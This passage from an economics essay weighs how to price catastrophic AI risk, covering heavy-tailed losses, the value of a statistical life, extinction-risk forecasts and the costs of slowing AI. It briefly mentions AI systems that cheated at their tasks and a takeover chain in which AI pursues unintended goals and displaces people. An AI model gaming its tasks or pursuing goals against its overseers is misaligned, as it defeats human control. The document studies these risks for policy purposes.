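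The first is that nobody knows how widely outcomes vary. Suppose y is the logarithm of C, so that a large negative y means economic ruin. People have to estimate s, the width of the distribution of y. In the climate case, s loosely represents how strongly the planet warms in response to greenhouse gases.

People also learn about s only from limited data. They start with a prior that gives large values of s a small weight, proportional to s^−k, and update it on n observations. Even if y has a thin-tailed normal distribution for any given s, a forecaster has to average over all the values of s consistent with the data, including some very large ones. This average has a power-law tail, in which the probability of a very low y falls like |y|^−(n+k) for any finite n. More data make the tail thinner but never exponential, because a finite sample contains few or none of the extreme events that would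 show how likely such events are.

The last premise is that marginal utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption, rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman used a standard formula in which marginal utility is C^−η, where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. At η = 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them. The theorem needs only that η is above zero. Accounts of it often say that utility itself must fall without limit, but that requires η to be at least 1.

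Marginal utility is e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls, while the probability shrinks only as a power of |y|. If η = 2 and n + k = 10, probability times marginal utility, ignoring constants, is about 0.002 at y = −5, 0.05 at y = −10 and 23,000 at y = −20. The sum over all outcomes is infinite, so society should apparently give up almost everything today for a slightly better future.

Weitzman did not recommend that. He set a floor under consumption, below which civilisation dies, and tied it to a number resembling the value of a statistical life. This number measures how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own end. With η = 2, the floor is 1 percent of today's consumption if the number is 100 times yearly consumption per person, and 0.1 percent if it is 1,000 times. He proved that, for any fixed amount of evidence, the value of an extra unit of future consumption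 grows without limit as this number grows. If the number is fixed, enough evidence brings that value back to an ordinary level.

The theorem proves that with any finite amount of data, the answer can still depend on how bad we assume the worst case is. It doesn't prove that society should spend everything on prevention, or that the tail dominates for any actual danger. In Weitzman's illustration, if the number representing how bad the catastrophe is equals 1,000, people would give up 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If the number is 100, the same formula gives 33 percent, and he doubted that anyone could estimate it to better than a factor of ten.

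### Bounded utility and other objections

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude many uncertain situations. His best example is an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay even when the chance of impact is 10^−1,000,000. No society behaves like that or should. This is a sound objection to the theorem's infinite result. At y = −20, where the products above become enormous, consumption is about one 485-millionth of today's, and nobody would be alive to value an extra unit.

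Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, found that a thin tail can justify more spending than a heavy one if marginal utility is capped. He compared a Pareto and an exponential distribution for future warming, both with about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C is 4.1 percent under the Pareto distribution and 0.7 percent under the exponential. Yet the exponential gives the larger benefit from cutting emissions if marginal utility stops rising at any temperature below nearly 10°C, by which point consumption in his model has fallen by about 90 percent. This is because it puts more probability on harmful but less extreme warming. A government can therefore have good reason to act even without a heavy tail, as in the worked example at p = 1 percent.

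Weitzman accepted that a limit removes the infinity, but replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that the result is a finite number that may be very large and depends on details nobody can defend, such as where the analyst cut off the tail. The table above has this problem. Weitzman (2011) later said he cared far more about the basic ideas than the technicalities.

Nordhaus also looked for evidence that tails are heavy enough to matter, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Among falls of at least 15 percent, the Pareto exponent was 4.2. In his simplified model, expected marginal utility becomes infinite only if η is at least one more than the exponent. Here η would have to be at least 5.2, and Pindyck puts the usual range at 1.5 to 4. Among falls of more than 70 percent, the exponent was 2.4, with a standard error of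 0.75, which lowers the threshold for η to 3.4, inside the usual range. The evidence is therefore least reassuring about the largest events. It also comes only from countries that could trade with, or get aid from, a world that had not collapsed.

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange objected that Weitzman's result concerns only the first tiny unit of consumption sent to the future. If that unit has infinite value, society should send more than a tiny amount, but the best amount can still be modest. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, agreed with the mathematics but pointed out that it assumes people can send consumption to the future with certainty, whereas climate policy changes the odds of disaster. In Millner's version, a policy's benefit is finite only if it makes the tail thin enough, and for some plausible parameter values no policy does.

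AI rules also change the odds of harm. A rule that halves the probability of every catastrophe halves the expected loss. The rule's benefit is therefore infinite if the expected loss is infinite. Nordhaus pointed out the opposite case, in which no policy can prevent the worst asteroid impacts. The tail then does not affect the choice of policy, however heavy it is. Supporters who use a heavy tail to justify an AI rule need to show that the rule would reduce the expected loss from the largest catastrophes, not only from common accidents.

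Millner thought the main weak point was the utility function. A suitably bounded one gives finite answers that barely depend on the tail, but choosing the bound requires deciding how bad the end of a society would be, which is both an ethical and an empirical question. Adding up individual preferences may not settle it, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total.

Critics also argued that governments can watch for trouble and change course. Weitzman agreed that this would be the right approach if the damage cleared quickly, but about 35 percent of the carbon dioxide added to the air is still there a century later. AI harms vary in this respect. A company can switch off a faulty model that it hosts, but nobody can recall published weights or a released virus.

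Weitzman's last argument was about disagreement between experts. If one expert says a house needs no fire insurance and an equally credible one says it needs full cover, the owner should lean toward full cover, because going without could mean losing the house, a much larger loss than an unnecessary premium. Suppose that, in the worked example with p at 0.1 percent, one expert says every catastrophe costs $10 trillion and another expects the Pareto tail without a limit. Giving them equal weight makes the rule worth $20 billion a year on average, although the first expert expects it to lose $5 billion. Because this method favors whoever describes the biggest disaster, the weight given to each expert needs as much scrutiny as the size of the disaster they predict.

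### Are AI losses heavy-tailed?

Weitzman and Nordhaus took opposite sides in the climate dispute, but both listed AI among other serious risks. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen rivals to climate change, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" among dangers whose tails deserved careful attention. Neither estimated a tail exponent, and nobody can yet estimate one for the largest AI losses.

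Insurers have some evidence about smaller harms. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that the worst AI incidents are getting worse, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over wrongful deaths in 2025. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the subject. A rising maximum is also weak evidence of a heavy tail, because more use produces a larger worst case even when the tail is thin, and businesses' spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025.

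Shared models are a stronger reason for concern. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could cause losses in many firms at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1 percent yearly chance of an AI failure costing $1 billion, for an expected total of $10 billion a year. If the failures are independent, more than 30 would occur in the same year less than once in a million years. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, the expected total is still $10 billion, but it comes from a 1 percent chance each year of losing $1 trillion. There would then be a 90 percent chance of no losses for ten years, and the arrangement would look safe during that time.

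This concentrates the entire expected loss in rare events, but it doesn't make the mean infinite. The loss can't exceed $1 trillion unless the damage spreads beyond the firms. Trout and colleagues suggest that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage might erase several trillion dollars of output if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew, as they did from terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001. They advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at a model provider, and they expect cover for societal-scale risks to need new institutions and government backing. Insurers who follow this advice will collect data mostly on small losses.

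Feedback can also produce a heavy tail. In a climate model by Roe and Baker that Millner uses, warming sets off further warming, and the total is the initial effect divided by 1 − f, where f is the strength of the feedback. The multiplier is 2 at f = 0.5, 10 at f = 0.9 and 100 at f = 0.99, so ordinary uncertainty about f becomes a heavy tail in the total. The same formula applies to an outbreak in which each case infects f others on average, though if f is above 1 the disease spreads until something stops it. A pandemic caused with AI's help would have this property, and self-copying malware might too.

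Past losses cannot show how far such a tail extends. *Dark Speculation* divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of, and the historical record covers only the first group. It calls the habit of inferring future risks from past ones the Lucretius problem. In the simplest version of its loss model, disasters arrive at random and their sizes are exponentially distributed. Using that version alone means assuming a thin tail before seeing any evidence, though a more general model follows. The paper proposes having insurers price detailed scenarios, as American terrorism insurers already do.

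The evidence therefore supports treating AI losses as heavy-tailed, but it doesn't support any particular tail exponent. A claim that the expected loss is infinite would rest on assumption alone.

### When the rule has a bad tail too

A heavy tail of possible harms favours regulation only if regulation has no comparable tail of its own. Weitzman asked how the tail of climate change compares with those of remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the planet), and admitted he did not know. A rule on frontier AI could delay a defence against a natural pandemic, give a government dangerous control over the technology, or leave a single licensed developer whose mistakes affect everyone.

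Suppose p is 1 percent and the rule halves it, at a compliance cost of $10 billion. Suppose the rule also creates a new danger that would cause the same loss, with yearly probability q. If the loss is $10 trillion, the rule pays for itself when q is below 0.4 percent. If the loss is $100 trillion, the limit is 0.49 percent. As the loss grows, the compliance cost matters less and the decision depends mostly on whether q is below half a percent, but nobody has a record from which to estimate either probability.

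A rule could also make catastrophes rarer but larger. Strict licensing might do this if it prevented most accidents but made everyone depend on one model. Suppose the yearly chance of a loss of at least $10 trillion is 1 percent without the rule and 0.5 percent with it, but the tail exponent is 1.5 without the rule and 1.1 with it.

| Largest loss allowed | Expected yearly loss without the rule ($bn) | With the rule ($bn) | Net benefit after the $10bn cost ($bn) |
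|---|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | 237 | 153 | +74 |
| $1,000 trillion | 280 | 235 | +35 |
| $10,000 trillion | 294 | 299 | −16 |
| No limit | 300 | 550 | −260 |

The rule makes catastrophes half as frequent, but it makes losses above about $57 trillion more frequent. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how much of the tail the analyst counts. If both tail exponents were 1 or below, both expected losses would be infinite and the net benefit, infinity minus infinity, would be undefined. Choosing the option with the least bad worst case (maximin) wouldn't help either if both worst cases were the end of civilisation.

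Heavy tails on both sides need not be equally heavy. Weitzman compared dangers by asking how far existing knowledge could thin their tails. He thought genetically modified crops less alarming than climate change because nature had already tried countless mutations without producing a plant that took over the world. He thought the same of asteroids because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit. Governments have more than a century of experience with licensing, inspection and liability rules, which have been costly and sometimes foolish but have seldom threatened whole societies. That experience thins the tail of an ordinary safety rule, but it is much less informative about a worldwide ban or a state monopoly on frontier AI, which have no close precedent.

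Design can further thin the tail of harms from a rule itself. A government can describe and limit the worst case of a testing requirement that expires unless lawmakers renew it, exempts work on vaccines, and leaves several developers in business. Pindyck adds that budgets limit how much a society can spend on avoiding catastrophes. If it would pay 10 percent of its income to avoid any one of twelve catastrophes, it still can't pay 120 percent to avoid them all. Money spent on the tail risk of AI can't be spent on the tail risks of pandemics and nuclear war, so a ministry that wants to justify an AI rule by tail risk should apply the same calculation to those dangers.

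## Putting a price on an AI catastrophe

So far the worked example has taken the size of the catastrophe as given. If an AI disaster killed many people, their deaths would make up most of its cost, so the analyst needs a price for a death. Regulators already use one routinely for car safety and air pollution.

### From small risks to a sum of money

The value of a statistical life is the total people would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that economists estimate these sums by asking people, or by observing what they pay for smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. American agencies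 rely mainly on the wage evidence. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

The $10 trillion catastrophe in the worked example equals one million American deaths at $10 million each, somewhat fewer than Covid caused. A disaster that killed all 340 million Americans would cost $3,400 trillion, or about 110 years of US output. For a disaster of that size, the rule in the example breaks even at an annual probability of 10 / (0.5 × 3,400,000), or about 1 in 170,000. The last column of the table shows a much weaker rule that costs the same.

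| American deaths | Cost at $10 million each | Break-even yearly probability if the rule halves the risk | If it cuts the risk by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10 |
| 34 million | $340 trillion | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 340 |
| 340 million | $3,400 trillion | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 3,400 |

### Does the price hold for everyone at once?

The $3,400 trillion figure is based on the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their chance of survival. The total looks absurd because nobody could pay it. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, warn that the value of a statistical life does not measure what a person would pay to avoid certain death, which might be far more, and that adding it up across a whole population may not give a sensible total. They still use it for pandemics, because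 even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying.

The same defence works for the rule in the example. Its $10 billion cost comes to about $29 a year for each American. At the break-even point, the rule lowers each person's yearly chance of dying by 1 in 340,000. People make roughly this kind of choice when they buy a bicycle helmet, so the analyst never has to ask what the whole country would pay to survive.

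The method becomes less reliable when the risk is large. Removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person at the usual rate, which is more than a year of US output per head. Removing a 10 percent chance would be worth $1 million, which most people do not have. The amount they can pay therefore stops rising in proportion to the risk, even though the risk matters to them as much as ever. An analyst who multiplies a 10 percent risk by $3,400 trillion gets $340 trillion, but learns little more than that the risk is intolerable.

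Extinction also differs from the accidents behind the wage data because it leaves no heirs. A worker who takes a dangerous job expects his family to outlive him and inherit his savings, and the premium he accepts partly reflects that. The usual figure also puts no value on people who would otherwise have been born. Both omissions suggest that $10 million per person is too low for extinction, though we can't tell from them by how much.

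### How much would Americans pay?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers what share of its income a country should spend on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, taking it as given that people will develop AI. He starts from Covid. Americans lost about 4 percent of GDP by cutting back economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he suggests that similar spending might be worthwhile.

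The comparison is loose, and Jones says he does not want to dwell on it. The pandemic was short, and he sees little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. The two numbers also measure different things, since the 0.3 percent is the share of people who died despite the precautions, while the 4 percent is the cost of saving people who would otherwise have died.

In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and safety spending. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity either dies out or survives for good, and more spending lowers the chance of extinction. She spends until the last dollar is worth as much to her in safety as in consumption. If s is the share of income she spends, the best choice satisfies

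s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the risk, η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and V is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. If her remaining life is worth $10 million and she consumes $56,000 a year, V is about 180. With a risk of 1 percent and a cautious η of 0.01, ηδV is 0.018, so she should spend about 1.8 percent of income.

For the full calculation, Jones assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending one year's entire GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. He then changes one assumption at a time.

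| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Spending can eliminate at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk, not half | 7.2 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Five years until the danger point | 16.9 |
| Twenty years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counted as well | 29.5 |

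Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the main assumptions drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, and zero in 33 percent, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. Jones told Stanford's business school that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026).

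These shares are hard to reconcile with Jones's own estimate that removing a 1 percent risk completely would be worth 5 to 10 percent of income a year if the danger comes once in the next ten to twenty years. In the baseline, people pay 15.8 percent a year for ten years to cut the risk only from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $85,000 of output per head, each person pays about $134,000 for safety worth about $33,000. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. With both in years, the best spending level under the baseline assumptions is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The simulated averages come from the same equation, so they must be too high as well.

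Spending could still be justified on the corrected arithmetic. The first dollar would pay for itself if money were about two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes, or if the risk were two and a half times as high. Safety research is a small field, and its best unfunded projects could be far more effective than that. The result depends heavily on how much risk a dollar removes, for which Jones has plausible guesses but no data. The worked example also relies on an untested assumption about effectiveness. A rule that halves the risk for $10 billion a year is several hundred times as effective per dollar as the spending in Jones's baseline, which is why it passes the cost-benefit test at such tiny probabilities.

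### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Some advocates of spending to reduce extinction risk rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept those sacrifices. They try to show that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify the spending.

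In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and list measures the US government could take against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that together they would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's chance of dying in such an event is at least five in nine, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 percent, as if every benefit arrived at the end of the decade, they are worth $646 billion, which is still well above the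 cost. About 80 percent of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3 percent discount rate and a 0.5-point cut in risk, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

The arithmetic is right, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine thousands of versions of our world, and they claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call that a low bar, which is reasonable for the whole package but less informative about AI. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of their roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, and nearly all the rest goes to protection against pandemics. On their most cautious figures, the AI spending would have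 to cut the decade's risk by only about 1 in 65,000 to pay for itself.

Critics pointed out that the calculation compares total benefit with total cost, whereas a government ought to consider the benefit of each additional dollar. Suppose the most effective $100 billion of the package delivered 0.08 of the 0.1 points, a benefit worth $517 billion. The other $300 billion would deliver a benefit worth only $129 billion, so the government should not spend it, even though the package as a whole passes the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley accepted the point but replied that their main calculation was deliberately pessimistic, and that on more reasonable assumptions each measure would plausibly pass by itself.

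The objection also applies to AI rules, which usually combine several requirements. A law might require developers to test models for help with biological weapons, report serious incidents and obtain a licence before training. If the tests provide most of the safety and the licence accounts for most of the cost, the law's total benefits can exceed its costs even though the licence's do not.

### Several catastrophes, one budget

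Pindyck's point about limited budgets also implies, as Martin and Pindyck (2015) explain in *Averting Catastrophes*, that a government can't price catastrophes one at a time. In one example, each of two disasters is certain to halve consumption at some future date unless society prevents it. If people faced only one, they would give up at most 33 percent of their consumption, now and later, to prevent it. If they faced both, they would give up 40 percent to prevent either one, because a poorer future makes each remaining dollar more valuable. To prevent both, they would give up 60 percent, not 80, because people who have already sacrificed a lot feel each further sacrifice more.

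Now suppose that preventing each disaster costs 35 percent of consumption. Each project is worth doing on its own, since 40 is more than 35. But once society has paid for one, the other is worth only 33 percent of what is left and still costs 35. The best policy is to prevent exactly one. Preventing both is better than preventing neither, so an analyst who compared only those two options would wrongly choose to prevent both.

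Choosing the most valuable project first and then working down the list can also go wrong. In one example with three catastrophes, society does best by preventing the second and third and accepting the one that looked most worth preventing. The only sure method is to compare every combination of projects.

Martin and Pindyck applied this to figures for seven dangers: a mega-virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. To put deaths on the same scale as lost output, they treated a given chance of dying as equivalent to a percentage drop in consumption five times as large. With moderate aversion to risk (η = 2, on the measure that Weitzman used), they found that society should prevent all but earthquakes and climate catastrophe. With strong aversion (η = 4), society should also prevent climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms,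 although preventing either would be worthwhile if considered alone. They stress that the figures are rough, and they did not include AI.

This hardly matters for a $10 billion rule, which costs about 0.03 percent of US output and leaves the budget for everything else almost unchanged. It matters a great deal for spending on the scale Jones proposes. If AI safety took 8 percent of GDP, protection against pandemics and nuclear war would have to be worth more to justify its cost.

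### How likely is it?

Pricing deaths in this way makes catastrophe so expensive that even tiny probabilities matter, and estimates of those probabilities vary widely. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies extinction risk, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning extinction or the permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, at 10 percent over a century. He multiplied a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a 20 percent chance that it would end in disaster. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers for a 2024 paper, and the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording.

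The Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in 2022 in which participants tried to persuade one another. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters said almost zero. These estimates predate the models now in use.

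If a forecaster spreads the risk evenly up to 2100, the rule that halves it breaks even at about a 0.05 percent chance of extinction by that date. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance well above this, so their disagreement does not affect the decision. For a rule that cut the risk by only 1 percent, the threshold would be about 2.3 percent, and the median expert would accept the rule while the median superforecaster would reject it.

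The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. She can count similar past events, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. She can reason from a trusted theory, as astronomers do when they work out the frequency of large asteroid impacts from that of small ones, but no such theory of AI exists. Otherwise she is relying on her own judgement, and they call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

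Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good track record can't reveal whether a forecaster overstates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports anything below 1 percent. Telling the two apart with confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore overstate rare dangers a hundredfold and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do overstate them, because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, and because under one common scoring rule the penalty for calling something impossible is unlimited if it then happens.

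They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also argue that a state owes people a reason they can accept before it limits their freedom, for instance by restricting the release of open models.

Tokson (2024), a law professor, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that this principle would strike down many existing laws. He points out that governments have long acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without knowing the exact odds. He also argues that history offers some guide. An analyst can break extinction by AI into steps: people build AI more capable than themselves, it pursues goals they did not intend, and it displaces them. Each step has partial precedents, such as programs that outplay people at chess, AI systems that have cheated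 at their tasks, and extinctions caused by humans or invasive species. The analyst can then estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities.

Ord's 10 percent comes from this kind of multiplication, which is a sensible way to show one's reasoning but does not make the answer precise. If the estimates for three steps could each be too high or too low by a factor of three, their product could be off by a factor of 27 either way. The history of invasive species is also weak evidence about the last step. Tokson says that most experts put the risk at 10 percent or more, but the median was 5 percent with one of the survey's wordings. He wants governments to choose the policy with the best worst case, a rule that needs no probabilities but has problems of its own.

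Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the forecasts are imprecise, but their policy conclusion does not follow. A government that rejects the example rule because the numbers are unreliable still acts as though the yearly chance of extinction were below 1 in 170,000, and it has no better evidence for that than its opponents have for 1 in 100. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk is also a forecast about an unprecedented event.

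However, their point about track records weakens the break-even calculation. Valuing a life at $10 million lowers the break-even probability to a level where nobody can tell a good forecaster from a bad one. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 1 in 20,000 a year and a sceptic who puts it at 1 in 2 million would look equally skilled on everything anyone could check, yet the rule passes only on the superforecaster's estimate.

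The value of preventing pandemics can be estimated without forecasting an unprecedented event. Shulman and Thornley note that disasters as bad as Covid have happened about once a century, and that one estimate put Covid's cost to the US at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of such a disaster from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures cost. A rule that stops AI models from helping people make pathogens could be credited with some of that benefit, but only for the pandemics that AI would help to cause.

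### Scenarios priced by underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Daniel Carpenter, Carson Ezell and co-authors) proposes that analysts describe particular catastrophes in detail instead of asking for the probability of "AI catastrophe". The idea comes from the US Treasury, which sends insurers descriptions of invented attacks as part of its terrorism insurance programme. In one, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. A light wind carries the contamination about 10 kilometres north-east. The Treasury asks each insurer what it would lose on damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Although no such attack has ever happened, insurers can estimate their losses because they know which buildings they cover downwind.

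For AI, one group would write the scenarios and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. An agency would combine the estimates with data on real incidents, publish the result and commission the next scenario. Carpenter and Ezell describe a scenario in which a terrorist uses an AI model to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, gets into a laboratory, and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars that 5,000 people ride that morning. If a tenth of them died, the 500 deaths would cost $5 billion at the usual rate of $10 million each. If the underwriters put the yearly chance of this type of event at 1 in 1,000, the scenario would add $5 million a year to the expected loss. The total across many such scenarios grows as people think of more.

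The paper's mathematics mostly formalises this. An analyst who looks only at past events, and notices just a quarter of the dangers that scenario writers would find, leaves out three-quarters of the expected loss from those dangers. If that loss is $20 billion a year, her estimate is $15 billion too low. As the paper notes, the underwriters' figures can't be checked against actual disasters, and it models their errors as random and averaging zero. This assumption is generous, because underwriters who read the same frightening story could all err in the same direction. Keeping the scenario writers and underwriters independent should help, as should making the underwriters price an alarming claim step by step, but the estimate would still omit dangers that nobody has imagined.

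The chance of any exact scenario, such as a particular bomb on a particular corner, is also practically nil, so the underwriter has to treat it as standing for a class of attacks and decide how wide that class is. The Treasury avoids this problem by asking mainly for loss estimates. Underwriters know much more about what contamination would do to a city centre than about how often terrorists will cause it. For an unprecedented AI attack, their probabilities would rest on judgement, as the forecasters' do.

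The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models tells developers to use the best current methods for modeling risk, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on what those methods are. Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of a reactor accident by breaking it into component failures. They can list most of the ways a reactor fails in advance, which is harder to do for AI. One leading proposal for AI builds scenarios and estimates the risk of each. Another uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes with a probability attached to each link, so that new test results can update the whole estimate. Both rely on experts for numbers, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones.

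Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, calls on the federal government to run the Treasury's exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise would mainly improve the estimates in the break-even formula other than the probability. A detailed scenario would replace the round $10 trillion with an itemised loss. It would also help officials judge how effective a rule would be, which Jones had to guess and the worked example sets at one half. In the subway case, a requirement to test whether models help with chemical weapons might stop the attacker at the start, but it would do nothing about the laboratory door or an attacker who uses a model whose weights are already public.

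## What slower AI costs and what it buys

The worked example has so far mostly left out the benefits that a rule delays by slowing AI. The delay also gives people time to make AI safer. The value of that time depends on the kind of danger and on how people use the time.

### Which rules slow AI

Many proposed rules would hardly slow AI. A developer that has to report serious incidents or let auditors read its test results pays for lawyers and staff but can train its next model on the same schedule. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that such policies reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now while building the capacity to regulate.

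Requiring tests before release could slow AI development, depending on how the requirement is designed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which an American government body, CAISI, must evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI cannot block a model, and if it misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. The deadline therefore limits the delay, but an understaffed CAISI that missed its deadlines would provide little protection.

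Other rules slow AI on purpose. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The following month the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways to do it:

- pause all improvement of frontier models;
- reserve minimum shares of each company's compute (its chips and data centres) for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent;
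- let companies use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to do AI research;
- cap the existential risk each company may create, for example at 1 percent a month, with outside assessors judging it.

The group, which forecasts AI progress, admits that its cap is enormously high. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### What a rule postpones

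Opportunity cost is the value of what people give up by choosing one thing over another. A Cato Institute paper on American state laws uses it to argue for restraint in regulating AI. In the short run, a rule costs the money spent on administering it plus the output firms forgo. In the long run, it also costs the products that nobody develops, which are easy to ignore because nobody sees them. The main risk the paper identifies is that rules will slow the spread of AI through the economy, much as if governments had obstructed the spread of electricity. It predicts that laws on the models themselves will cost more than laws on particular abuses, because they affect more uses.

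The paper cites forecasts by Goldman Sachs and others that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 percent in the next few years. If the gain is 2 percent, or about $2 trillion a year, and builds up evenly over five years, each year's gain is $400 billion larger than the last. A rule that keeps AI one month behind then postpones a twelfth of that increase, about $33 billion of output a year. The table adds this to the compliance cost of the rule in the worked example and gives the new break-even probability.

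| How far the rule holds AI back | Break-even probability if AI adds 2% to world output | If AI adds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One month | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Three months | 2.2% | 10% |
| One year | 8.2% | 40% |

Advocates of restraint are right that the postponed benefits can decide the matter. Few forecasters think a $10 trillion AI catastrophe has an 8 percent chance of happening each year. But a reporting rule belongs in or near the first row of the table. The forecasts also cover everything AI might add, and much of the gain over the next few years will probably come from firms learning to use existing models. A pause on training stronger models would leave the existing ones on the market and might even free chips to run them.

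The thresholds fall steeply if the catastrophe is larger. If it killed all 8 billion people and each life is valued at $10 million, a rule that held AI back by a year would break even at a yearly probability of about 1 in 98,000. This calculation values a dollar of extra output the same however rich people become, which is a poor assumption for a technology that might make them many times richer.

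### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones (2023) dropped that assumption in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run it. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their yearly consumption. Call this ratio v. Running AI for another year adds 10 percent to consumption and costs 1 percent of v, so it is worthwhile until v reaches 10. In general, the stopping point is

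v = growth rate / yearly risk.

As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar means less to them while life is still worth having. How fast v rises depends on risk aversion, measured by the same η that Weitzman used. If η is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v rises slowly. Consumption has to grow 55-fold for v to go from 6 to 10, which takes 40 years of AI and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction over those years. If η is 2, v goes from 6 to 10 when consumption rises by only 57 percent.

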